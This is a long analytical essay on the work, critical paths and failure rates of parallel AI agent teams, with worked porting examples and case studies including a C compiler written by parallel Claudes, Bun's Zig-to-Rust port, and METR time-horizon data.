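Racing one of several parallel steps saves little time. If only one of the six modules gets three copies, the porting stage shortens by less than two minutes on average, because integration usually still has to wait for another slow module. Giving all six modules three copies shortens the stage from 3.97 to 3.10 hours but adds 22.5 agent-hours. Racing integration is a much better use of compute. If integration takes 1 or 3 hours with equal probability, three copies save 0.75 hours on average and add only 1.75 agent-hours.

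The orchestrator can also start a second copy only when a step is running late. In the earlier example, where each module usually takes 2 hours but has a 10% chance of taking 12, the job took 12.7 hours on average. If the orchestrator starts a backup agent on any module unfinished after 2 hours, the average falls to 9.4 hours. The porting also uses less compute, about 15.4 agent-hours instead of 18, because the backup usually finishes first and the orchestrator can then stop the stuck agent. However, if the module itself is hard, the backup will probably get stuck too.

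Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, raced whole teams on GAIA. Their system, M1-Parallel, gives the same question to several independent teams and returns the first answer. Every team used GPT-4o, by now an old model. Compared with a single team:

| Teams racing | Speedup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
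| 5 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Three teams cost less than three times as much as one, because all of them stop early. On the easiest questions, the fastest team took 125 seconds on average, the second 202 and the slowest 301. But the cost grows faster than the speedup, and the last two teams add little.

M1-Parallel returns the first answer without checking it, so if a team gives up quickly with a wrong answer, that becomes the final answer. This didn't reduce the number of questions solved, but it could matter more in a job where later steps build on the answer. Asking the teams for different plans didn't help. On the easiest questions, those plans did slightly worse than independent plans from the same prompt, perhaps because the planner added unnecessary steps to make them different. Zhang and colleagues also tested using the extra teams for accuracy instead of speed, by waiting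 for every team and combining the answers. This improves accuracy but takes longer.

Racing whole runs also saves less time than racing each step, because every run has both fast and slow steps. Consider a chain of ten steps that are each equally likely to take 2 or 4 hours, for an average total of 30 hours. Racing three complete runs takes 27.4 hours on average, while racing three copies of every step takes 22.5 hours. After each step, however, the losing agents have to pick up the winner's result. If that takes more than about half an hour per step, racing each step is no faster than racing whole runs.

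### Matching models to slack

Different steps can also go to different models. Suppose a faster model finishes any step in half the time but costs three times as much per hour. Compare using it on the modules with using it on the three steps that every critical path shares, measuring cost in hours of the standard model:

| Steps given to the faster model | Hours saved with six agents | Extra cost | Extra cost per hour saved |
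|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces, integration and testing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All six modules | 1.5 | 9 | 6 |

The first option costs a sixth as much per hour saved. A planner can also assign any step with enough slack to a slower, cheaper model. If one module takes 1 hour to port and the others take 3, a model that is three times slower can port it without delaying integration.

Using a cheaper, slower model for a module off the critical path depends on predicting durations, which models do poorly, and on the cheaper model's work being good enough. If integration reveals errors in that module, the repair happens on the critical path, where there is no slack. Two consecutive steps run on slower models can also use up the slack they share.

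Bai and colleagues ran a related test on database tasks with simulated waits of 2 seconds, using a smaller model instead of the main model to guess the next tool call. The smaller model took 0.32 seconds instead of 0.97, but only 59.0% of its guesses matched the real call exactly, compared with 79.2% for the main model. Both models usually finished guessing early enough that the delay didn't matter, so the smaller model's speed was "off the critical path". Its errors caused 317 wasted tool runs instead of 154, and it hid less of the waiting time. Speeding up a step with slack doesn't shorten the task, so the planner should choose among models that are fast enough by accuracy and price.

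We have much less evidence for long jobs. Cursor's SQLite experiment assigned models by role, one for planning and another for coding. Many workers often have to wait for a planner's decisions, so role is a rough guide to which steps are critical, but a worker's step can also be on the critical path.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent worked in a loop on its own copy of the code, chose its next task, and reserved it by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to reserve the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose another.

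Sixteen agents building a compiler worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could choose a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The next goal, compiling the Linux kernel, was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

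Carlini used GCC, a compiler that already handles the kernel, to break the problem up. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the randomly chosen files were not the problem. If it failed, the test program could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

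Using GCC as a reference compiler removed some of the dependencies between bug fixes. Without it, an early bug could hide every later one. Suppose there are 32 bugs, each hidden by the one before it, and each takes an hour to fix. The span is 32 hours, however many agents are running. If GCC lets agents find the bugs independently, the span falls to 1 hour, and 16 agents can finish in 2 hours. Some dependencies remained because certain pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both, and Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs.

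This solution requires a working version of what the agents are building. Many jobs don't have one, but a port can use the original program.

Over two weeks, the agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of model time to write a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though on x86 it still needs GCC for an early part of the startup code. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features frequently broke existing ones. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed by its quality, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini didn't repeat the project with only one agent, so we don't know the speedup.

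### The port of Bun to Rust

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a close real-world match for the porting example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release model from Anthropic, which employs him and acquired Bun in December 2025. The speed and cost figures are his own.

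He settled shared decisions first. Over about three hours, he and Claude chose a Rust pattern to replace each Zig pattern, and Claude wrote the choices into a guide. Agents then analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to state explicitly, and recorded the results in a second document. Finally, they translated 3 of the 1,448 files as a trial.

The full run failed within minutes because agents shared one folder and used version control commands that hid or erased one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups of sixteen, each with its own copy of the code. For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth fixed them. At the peak, agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

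According to the commit log, they added nearly 800,000 lines on the first day, while the finished change added about a million. None of that code worked yet. The remaining ten days went mainly into making it work, so writing the code twice as fast would probably have saved less than a day.

The rest of the project was a chain of stages, and agents could work in parallel only within a stage:

1. Agents untangled packages that depended on one another in circles, which revealed about 16,000 compiler errors.
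2. Up to 64 agents fixed the errors, package by package.
3. The program had to link, start without crashing and run a single test file.
4. Agents fixed failing tests on one machine, and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The last stage also ended in a join, because Sumner wanted every platform to pass before he merged the code. Windows first passed all its tests on 11 May, almost a day after Linux. All six platforms passed together on 14 May, and he merged the port that day.

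Sumner tried to break the circular dependencies between packages before the port began, but some remained. Instead of starting over, he had agents decide where the affected code should go and then move it. Shared machines also caused delays. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and some tests filled the disk and crashed the machine.

Sumner estimates that the port cost about $165,000 at standard prices and would have taken three engineers about a year. The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In a July blog post, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the new version is in real use.

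### Human review as a step on the chain

Sumner didn't review all the code himself. Reading a million new lines at 500 lines an hour would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. He read a lot of it alongside the original, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and following the guides. Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million individual checks on Linux, replaced much of the review a person might otherwise have done.

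In the porting example, suppose one person has to spend an hour reviewing each module before integration. With six agents, the modules are ready at hour 5, the reviewer finishes at hour 11, and the job ends at hour 15 instead of 9. With three agents, the job would also end at hour 15, because they complete three modules by hour 5 and three more by hour 8, which keeps the reviewer busy throughout. If the agents could port the modules instantly, the job would take 12 hours. Adding a second reviewer to the six-agent job would also cut it to 12 hours.

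*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. The study covered more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total usage did not.

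They attribute the drop to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one kind of effort can replace the other, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a rough sense of what 0.25 implies, write A for AI effort and H for human effort, and suppose they matter equally. A standard formula from economics then gives:

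output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. If A then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.26, because the part that doesn't speed up limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law.

This evidence doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare a release, and any of those steps could hold up a finished change. More commits may also mean smaller commits, in which case the 180% figure overstates how much extra work was ready to ship.

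He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured review directly at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 of them, from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared the end of that period with early 2025:

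| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

As agents wrote more code, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Careful review did not speed up. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, and almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

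Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This correlation may not be causal, because the labelled changes may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

These results support treating careful human review as a step with limited capacity, but they don't show that it determines how fast a company can work. Output still doubled, because the company let many changes through with an automated review or a quick approval. This removed some of the dependencies on a person from the graph. The study also measures changes per month, not the critical path of any single job. Developers can work on something else while a change waits for review, so a delay to one change need not reduce monthly output.

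Removing the arrow risks letting mistakes through. The share of pull requests that were merged stayed nearly flat, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that these measures don't capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. A defect that a reviewer would have caught may take the company time to fix much later, after the study period.

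## Judging whether work or span limits an agent's success

The calculations so far mostly give a job's finishing time and rest on the assumption that agents eventually get every step right. But agents often fail on long jobs. To prevent that, a planner has to know whether failure depends on the amount of work, the length of the longest chain, or something else.

### Time horizons measure work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task agents can handle, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, normally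 six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts their success from human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A person working alone does one step at a time, so their time on a task equals its work, whatever the shape of the dependency graph. If a person ports the program at an agent's speed, the port counts as a 24-hour task, even in the version with the longer span, where the second module has to wait for the first.

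METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the problems. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The span of such a task is nearly equal to its work. Agents succeed less often on METR's longer tasks, but work and span probably grow together across those tasks, so we can't tell from these results which one causes the drop.

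Horizons have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series of models since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, puts it at four months. The estimates have also become less certain. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May it has called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a 24-hour job like the port was too long for that suite. In November, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which according to Newsroom America adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

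*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes an index that can cover both work and span. It defines a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The paper extends this to a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t.

Work and span limit a group of n people as well as a team of agents. An index with only t records the port as a 24-hour job, while an index that includes n also records that six people can finish it in 9 hours and that no group can finish it in 8.

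Ngo doesn't limit how many copies of the AI may run. He expects that once a system can do a task at all, it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's compute. He also thinks people can almost always break projects longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into subtasks that don't require the full context. He sees staying coherent over time as the harder problem, partly because a model moves further from its training data the longer it runs.

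A commenter on the post objected that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. But several agents could split the book by chapter, while the sensor designer spends the month building up connected ideas that each later decision relies on. Ngo replied that a good month-long summary would need such ideas too. He agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than the objection suggests.

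### Three models of failure

Whether work or span limits an agent's success depends on how the agent fails. In the three models below, a fatal error is an unrepaired error that ruins the final result.

The simplest model has a constant rate of fatal errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it to explain METR's data, by analogy with radioactive decay. His reasoning was that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. Ord measured the rate per hour of human time. If agents make fatal errors at 0.03 per hour of work, the porting job succeeds with probability:

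success = e^(−0.03 × 24) = 49%

In this model, success depends only on the amount of work, so the dependency graph makes no difference. Each module succeeds with probability e^(−0.09), or 91%, and all six succeed 58% of the time, whether one agent ports them in sequence or six agents port them at once. The six hours of serial work succeed 84% of the time, so the whole job again succeeds 49% of the time (0.58 × 0.84). Using more agents can even reduce success, because relearning the code adds work. If six subagents each spend an hour on it, the job takes 30 agent-hours and success falls to 41%.

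The second model adds a check after every step. If a check catches 90% of the errors, and the agent then redoes the step, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 0.03 to 0.003 an hour:

success = e^(−0.003 × 24) = 93%

The amount of work still matters, but the quality of checking matters much more. Without checks, halving the work to 12 hours would raise success only to 70%, and the job would have to shrink to 2.4 hours to reach 93%. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking all nine steps adds 2.25 hours of work and lengthens the span from 9 hours to 10, because four of the steps lie on the critical path. Redoing the failed steps adds a little under 2 hours of work on average.

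In the third model, an agent becomes less reliable the longer it runs, for example because its context fills up with old results and abandoned plans. Suppose the error rate after t hours of running is 0.003t an hour. The errors an agent can expect over a run of t hours then add up to 0.0015t², so doubling the length of a run quadruples them. One agent doing the whole port succeeds with probability:

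success = e^(−0.0015 × 24²) = 42%

If a fresh agent does each step, the three 2-hour steps and six 3-hour steps together give:

success = e^(−0.0015 × (3 × 2² + 6 × 3²)) = 91%

The job has the same amount of work in both cases, but the longest stretch that a single instance has to hold in its context falls from 24 hours to 3.

That stretch is easy to confuse with the span. Suppose the 24 hours of work form a single chain of eight 3-hour steps, so the span is also 24 hours. If a fresh agent takes over at each step, success is still 90%, because the steps have to run in order but don't all need the same agent. An agent that does the whole job alone has to run for 24 hours, even if the span is short. The stretch equals the span only if one agent does the whole critical path. In the port, that agent would do the interfaces, one module, integration and testing, while five others did the remaining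 modules. Success would then be 83%.

The table compares the three models. In the row with relearning, every agent after the first needs an extra hour, so the job takes 32 agent-hours.

| How agents do the job | Constant rate | 90% of errors caught | Rate grows with running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 49% | 93% | 42% |
| A fresh agent for each step | 49% | 93% | 91% |
| A fresh agent for each step, with relearning | 38% | 91% | 84% |
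| Chain of eight 3-hour steps, a fresh agent for each | 49% | 93% | 90% |
| Twelve modules instead of six, a fresh agent for each step | 28% | 88% | 84% |

Fresh agents help only if each one can start from what the last one hands over. The eight-step chain has seven hand-offs. If each loses something essential 10% of the time, success falls from 90% to about 43%, hardly better than one agent doing everything. An agent porting a module needs the interfaces and the original code, which both fit in a short hand-off. An agent halfway through a difficult bug may need most of what its predecessor learned. METR's debugging example is of this kind, and Ngo's claim about long projects is, in effect, that such jobs are rare.

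How often an agent should hand over depends on how long the next agent takes to relearn the job. If relearning takes an hour and hand-offs lose no information, the third model gives the highest success when each agent does an hour of new work and then hands over. Longer stretches lower success because agents become less reliable the longer they work, and shorter ones lower it because agents spend most of their time relearning. Real hand-offs lose information, so longer stretches are probably better in practice.

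### What time-horizon data can and can't show

If an agent's error rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For example, an agent with an error rate of 0.03 an hour has a 50% horizon of 23 hours and an 80% horizon of 7.4 hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate predicts, with agents failing more often than predicted on short tasks and less often on long ones.

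In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the error rate probably falls as a task goes on. That would contradict both the constant-rate model and the model in which agents get worse over time. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because the curve is based on comparisons between different tasks and doesn't track any one task over time.

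Suppose half of all tasks have a constant error rate of 0.01 an hour and the other half, the hard tasks, have a constant rate of 0.1. Success is then 64% on 10-hour tasks and 44% on 24-hour tasks. The hard tasks mostly fail at either length, so the successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy half. Someone who fitted a single curve to all the tasks would calculate an error rate of 0.045 an hour for the first 10 hours and 0.027 for the next 14, and might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they go.

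Tasks of the same length do differ this much. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them.

The time people take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both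 are tenfold increases.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives internal OpenAI figures that are consistent with this. Agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. If every task had the same constant error rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, so agents would complete only 21% of the longer tasks. The kind of task made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

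Zhao proposes using repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. Suppose the chance of success on a task is

success = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here t is the human time, Z is how hard this particular task is for the agent, and s sets the time scale. The error rate stays constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 and falls if k < 1. The chance that two independent runs of the same task both succeed is the square of this probability. Squaring doubles the exponent, so the result equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task 2^(1/k) times as long.

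In the constant-rate model, one agent completes the 24-hour port twice in a row 24% of the time, the same as its chance of completing one 48-hour job. In the third model, where k = 2, it completes the port twice in a row 18% of the time, the same as its chance of completing one 34-hour job. The gap between the curve for one success and the curve for two therefore determines k, even if Z varies from task to task.

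Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling error rate for any model. The data pointed to a rising error rate for all five leading models in the older release and, in the main analysis, for nine of ten leading models in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten gave a clear result.

Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The error rate might rise during a task, as in the third model. Or longer tasks might be disproportionately hard for AI from the start, in which case a fresh agent wouldn't help. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that runs of the same task fail independently. Zhao says the data can't verify these assumptions.

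### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

Experiments that change how agents share a job give more direct evidence. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, across six benchmarks and 260 configurations.

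Every system had the same tools, prompts and total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than the single agent did. The study therefore tests what a team adds for the same compute, not how much sooner a team could finish.

Four of the benchmarks had between 50 and 100 tasks for each configuration:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Teams compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
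| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 57% to 81% better |
| Web research | 31.8% | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% to 70% worse |

The percentages in the last column are relative. On financial analysis, the best team had an orchestrator and scored 63.1%. On the planning benchmark, the worst team had agents that worked separately and scored 17.0%. The other two benchmarks, on software engineering and command-line work, had only 20 tasks each, and teams ranged from 19% worse to 2% better.

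The run logs show why the results differ. A financial question has parts that agents can research at the same time, such as regulatory filings and news. A single agent had to search them one after another and ran out of steps before covering them all in depth. The planning tasks were short chains of steps. To make a wall block, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials to the crafting grid and crafted the block. A team with an orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, though only the crafting needed its own agent. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

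A long span doesn't explain the teams' failures on the planning benchmark, because the single agent faced the same dependencies and scored 56.8%. The teams did worse because they divided a chain among agents that then had to coordinate. They also didn't use the approach recommended under the third failure model, in which one agent finishes a stretch of the chain and passes the result to a fresh one. In the shared-codebase experiment described earlier, one such hand-off closed most or all of the gap between two agents and one. The Minecraft tasks were probably too short for a fresh context to matter anyway.

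Kim and colleagues give a second explanation for when teams help. They found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent scores above about 45%, since there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead remains. A single agent scored below that level on the financial benchmark and above it on the planning benchmark, so either explanation could account for the contrast between them. The other two rows suggest that task structure also matters, because teams gained little on web research despite the low single-agent score and lost little on workplace tasks despite the high one.

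Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict performance from measures such as message density, overlap between agents' outputs, and the single agent's score. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, so it predicts a system's score poorly. It is better at ranking designs, and picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations. But several of its inputs come from logs of finished runs, so a planner would first need to try each design on a sample of tasks.

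The study supports the model in which checking matters, though less strongly than its most quoted figures suggest. Errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator that checked their work. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams failed. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

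### A million steps in a row

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a job whose work and span are equal: the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and each move depends on the position left by the previous one. The paper's system, MAKER, made every move correctly.

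MAKER completed this run, so a long chain alone is not enough to make agents fail. It uses a separate agent for each move, which keeps every context short. It also asks for each move several times and takes a vote. In one version, the first answer to collect a set number of votes wins.

Suppose one call gives a wrong move once in 1,000 tries. Without voting, that is about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle, so a perfect run is practically impossible even though every agent starts fresh. If the first answer to reach three votes wins, a wrong move needs three wrong votes before three right ones arrive. Assuming errors are independent, this happens with a probability of at most about 10 × 0.001³, or once in 100 million steps, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time.

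If each call were wrong once in 100 tries, three votes per step would leave about 10 errors in the million-step puzzle, and five would raise the chance of solving it without error to about 99%. Most of MAKER's calls went into the first three votes per step, so voting roughly triples the work. The votes on one move can run at the same time, so the chain stays a million steps long. If each step took one second, the run would last about 12 days, however many agents were available.

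The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. If something about a position misleads the model, most of its answers may be wrong in the same way, and the wrong move wins the vote. A few steps did need many more rounds of voting than the others. MAKER reduces this risk by red-flagging, which means discarding replies that show signs of confusion.

The puzzle also has features that most long jobs lack. The researchers gave the agents the winning strategy, so no agent had to plan or discover anything. Each step has one correct move, so a program can count votes by checking whether two answers are identical. A fresh agent can also continue from the current position of the 20 disks just as well without knowing the earlier moves.

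In the porting job, the interfaces step has many acceptable answers, and a poor choice may not show until integration. Two agents that port the same module will write different code, so they can't vote on it line by line, but they can run the original program's tests on both versions instead. Cutting the port into steps as small as a single puzzle move would also multiply the hand-offs, and each would need more context than the positions of the disks.

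### Experiments that would separate the models

MAKER combined fresh contexts with a strict check on every step, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. METR's curve mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Telling the three models apart requires experiments that change one thing at a time on the same job.

The simplest test would compare a single agent running the 24-hour port with a series of fresh agents, each taking over after a few hours from a written summary. If the error rate is constant, the fresh agents should do slightly worse because each has to relearn some of the work. If the rate grows with running time, success should rise from 42% to about 84%, provided the summaries are good. A poor result would be ambiguous, since the hand-offs could have failed.

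Another test uses a single agent, which avoids hand-offs. The agent ports the six modules one after another, and researchers shuffle the order between runs so that differences in difficulty average out. Under the constant rate, each module has an 8.6% chance of a fatal error, whatever its position. Under the growing rate, the chance rises from 3.1% for the first module to 15.3% for the last. Researchers can't separate the effects of position and difficulty using logs of ordinary runs, because integration and testing always come late and may be harder.

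Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each. For the port, one version of the task could end at hour 12 and another at hour 24. Under the constant rate, 70% of runs would still be sound at hour 12, and 70% of those would stay sound to the end. Under the growing rate, 81% would still be sound at hour 12, and 52% of those would stay sound to the end.

To measure how well agents check for errors, researchers can plant some, for example by changing a data type in the interfaces before the agents start on the modules. The share of planted errors that the agents find estimates their catch rate. Timing also matters, because an error found during work on the first module wastes about an hour of an agent's time, while one found at integration can waste up to 18 hours of porting.

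Natural experiments on checking exist, but they are hard to interpret. METR's original paper noted that agents struggled most where they lacked clear feedback. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found continued gains on tasks with automatic checks and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The second model predicts these results, since an agent can't fix an error that nothing reveals. But tasks with automatic checks are also easier to train on, so models may simply be better at them. Planting the same errors in two versions of a job, one with tests that agents can run and one without, would show how much the checks contribute.

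## Deciding how many instances to put on one problem

Hand-offs and checks make a single attempt at a job more reliable. A planner with spare compute can also run more instances. Agents can split the job, for example by each porting one module. They can repeat it, with each agent doing the whole job alone and a checker keeping the best result. Or they can collaborate, which here means working on the same problem at the same time and sharing what they find.

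The porting job shows how these differ in work and finishing time. At the assumed constant error rate of 0.03 an hour, one attempt succeeds 49% of the time. Splitting the job among six agents cuts the finishing time from 24 hours to 9, the span, but leaves the work at 24 hours and the chance of success at 49%.

Repeating the job three times raises the work to 72 hours, and the three agents finish at hour 24, no sooner than one would. But if their errors are independent and the checker can always recognize a sound port, the job fails only when all three attempts fail:

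success = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.72))³ ≈ 86%

Unlike isolated agents, collaborating agents can continue from whichever intermediate result is best. Suppose three agents all do every step, and after each step a checker picks a sound version for all three to build on. The work is again 72 hours, but the job fails only if all three go wrong on the same step. That happens about 0.06% of the time for a module and 0.02% for each of the other steps.

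| How agents do the job | Agents | Work (h) | Finish (h) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 1 | 24 | 24 | 49% |
| Six agents split the job | 6 | 24 | 9 | 49% |
| Three agents each do the whole job | 3 | 72 | 24 | 86% |
| Three teams of six each do the whole job | 18 | 72 | 9 | 86% |
| Three agents share the best version of every step | 3 | 72 | 24 | 99.6% |

The table leaves out relearning and the time agents need to compare results. If they spend 15 minutes comparing after each of the nine steps, the work in the last row finishes at hour 26.25.

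A planner who isn't in a hurry can use fewer agent-hours by running the attempts one at a time. One agent makes an attempt, the checker tests it, and another agent starts only if the previous port is unsound. With a limit of three attempts, the chance of success is still 86%. The job uses 43 agent-hours on average instead of 72, but it takes 43 hours on average instead of 24.

### What repetition needs

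The 86% holds only if attempts fail independently. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the jobs and 8% of the time on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 49% of the time, but at least one of three attempts succeeds only 61% of the time, because repeating the harder jobs rarely helps. METR's repeated runs suggest that such jobs are common, since its GPT-5 agent failed every time on about a third of the tasks near the agent's time horizon.

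The checker matters as much. Suppose the original program's tests pass every sound port and one in five unsound ports, and the planner picks at random among the ports that pass. Three attempts succeed 77% of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 83%, because the planner would still sometimes pick an unsound port.

Repetition also gets expensive quickly as jobs get longer. With the same error rate, independent errors and a perfect checker, reaching 95% takes:

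| Length of the job (h) | Success of one attempt | Attempts needed for 95% | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49% | 5 | 120 |
| 48 | 24% | 12 | 576 |
| 72 | 12% | 25 | 1,800 |

An intermediate check reduces the agent-hours needed. If the checker can identify a sound attempt halfway through the 48-hour job, six attempts at each half give a 96% chance of success with 288 agent-hours.

### The best of N scored attempts

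Many jobs have results that vary by degree, such as how fast a program runs or how many tests a port passes. For these jobs, best-of-N, which means making N independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest score, improves the result gradually as N grows.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a standard model of this. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

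expected best of N = μ + σ × a_N ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Here a_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The approximation estimates a_N as the score that only one attempt in N would beat. The chance that a score lies more than u standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N). This leaves out smaller terms, so it overestimates a_N for the numbers of attempts here.

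Suppose an agent's ports pass 70% of the original program's tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Attempts (N) | √(2 ln N) | Exact a_N | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 85.4 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 88.7 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 95.1 |
| 200 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 97.5 |

The first nine extra attempts add 15.4 points, the next 90 add 9.7 and the next 100 add 2.4. The gains shrink because a new attempt helps only if it beats the best earlier one, and very high scores are rare. The model also fails near the maximum score, predicting an impossible 102% for 1,000 attempts.

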